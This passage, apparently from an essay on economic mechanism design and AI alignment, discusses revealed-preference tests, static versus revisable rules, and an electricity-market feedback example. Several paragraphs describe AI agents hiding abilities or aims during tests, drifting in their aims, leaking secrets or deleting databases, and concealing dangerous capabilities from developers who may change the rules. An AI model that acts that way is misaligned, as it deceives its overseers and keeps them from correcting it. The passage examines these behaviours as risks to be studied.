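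Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that measured preferences can depend on the prompt and suggest treating their results as conditional on that prompt. A designer who changes the prompt may then have to start again with a different type, and users of an AI agent write new prompts all the time. Consistent choices also don't guarantee that incentives will work. Wang and colleagues mention an experiment in which Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to get better work from them and found no reliable effect.

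Gans and Holden (2026) titled their paper *Are Revealed Preferences All You Need for AI Alignment?* Within the theory of Bergemann, Koh and Morris, the answer is no, because choices made during a test are themselves reports. A model that hides an ability or an aim can make perfectly consistent choices that indicate the wrong type.

### Rules that someone can revise

The theory is also static. The designer fixes the rules, the agent reports and acts, and the process ends. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a single "action" could stand for a long sequence of steps, so the theory can in principle cover long tasks, although the calculations become much harder. In their view, a more basic limitation is that a real designer may change the rules after seeing what the agent does.

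The economist Lynne Kiesling makes this her main objection on the blog Knowledge Problem. In her view, testing a model once and then deploying it leaves nothing to correct the system if the designer has made a mistake. She prefers the feedback engineers use, in which a system repeatedly compares its condition with a target and acts to reduce the difference. The designer in the theory also has fixed beliefs, whereas an institution gives someone the authority to revise its rules. She suggests this may be the difference between a mechanism and an institution.

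Her example is an electricity market on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State. For a year, devices in more than a hundred homes took part in a double auction that set a new price every few minutes. When demand approached the capacity of the local power line, the price rose and the devices used less, without anyone having to know in advance how much each household valued warm water at a given hour. Households that paid these prices saved 27% on their bills, and peak demand fell by 15% to 17%.

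The example shows that feedback can replace some of the designer's knowledge, but the market had two advantages that AI developers often lack. Everyone could tell when the system was off target because a meter measured the load on the line, whereas no such meter exists for drift in an agent's aims. An overloaded line also gives some time to react, while an agent can leak a secret or delete a database in less than a second. One reader of Knowledge Problem replied that an auction every five minutes would come far too late to prevent such actions.

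Freedom to revise the rules lets a developer correct its mistakes, but it also gives capable agents a reason to hide what they can do. In the theory, the designer commits to its rules, and the agent reports honestly because it knows what will follow. If the developer can change the rules later, an agent that reveals a dangerous ability in return for a bonus has to trust the developer not to use the information against it. Economists know the same problem from factories, where workers slow down if they expect a good month to raise next month's quota.
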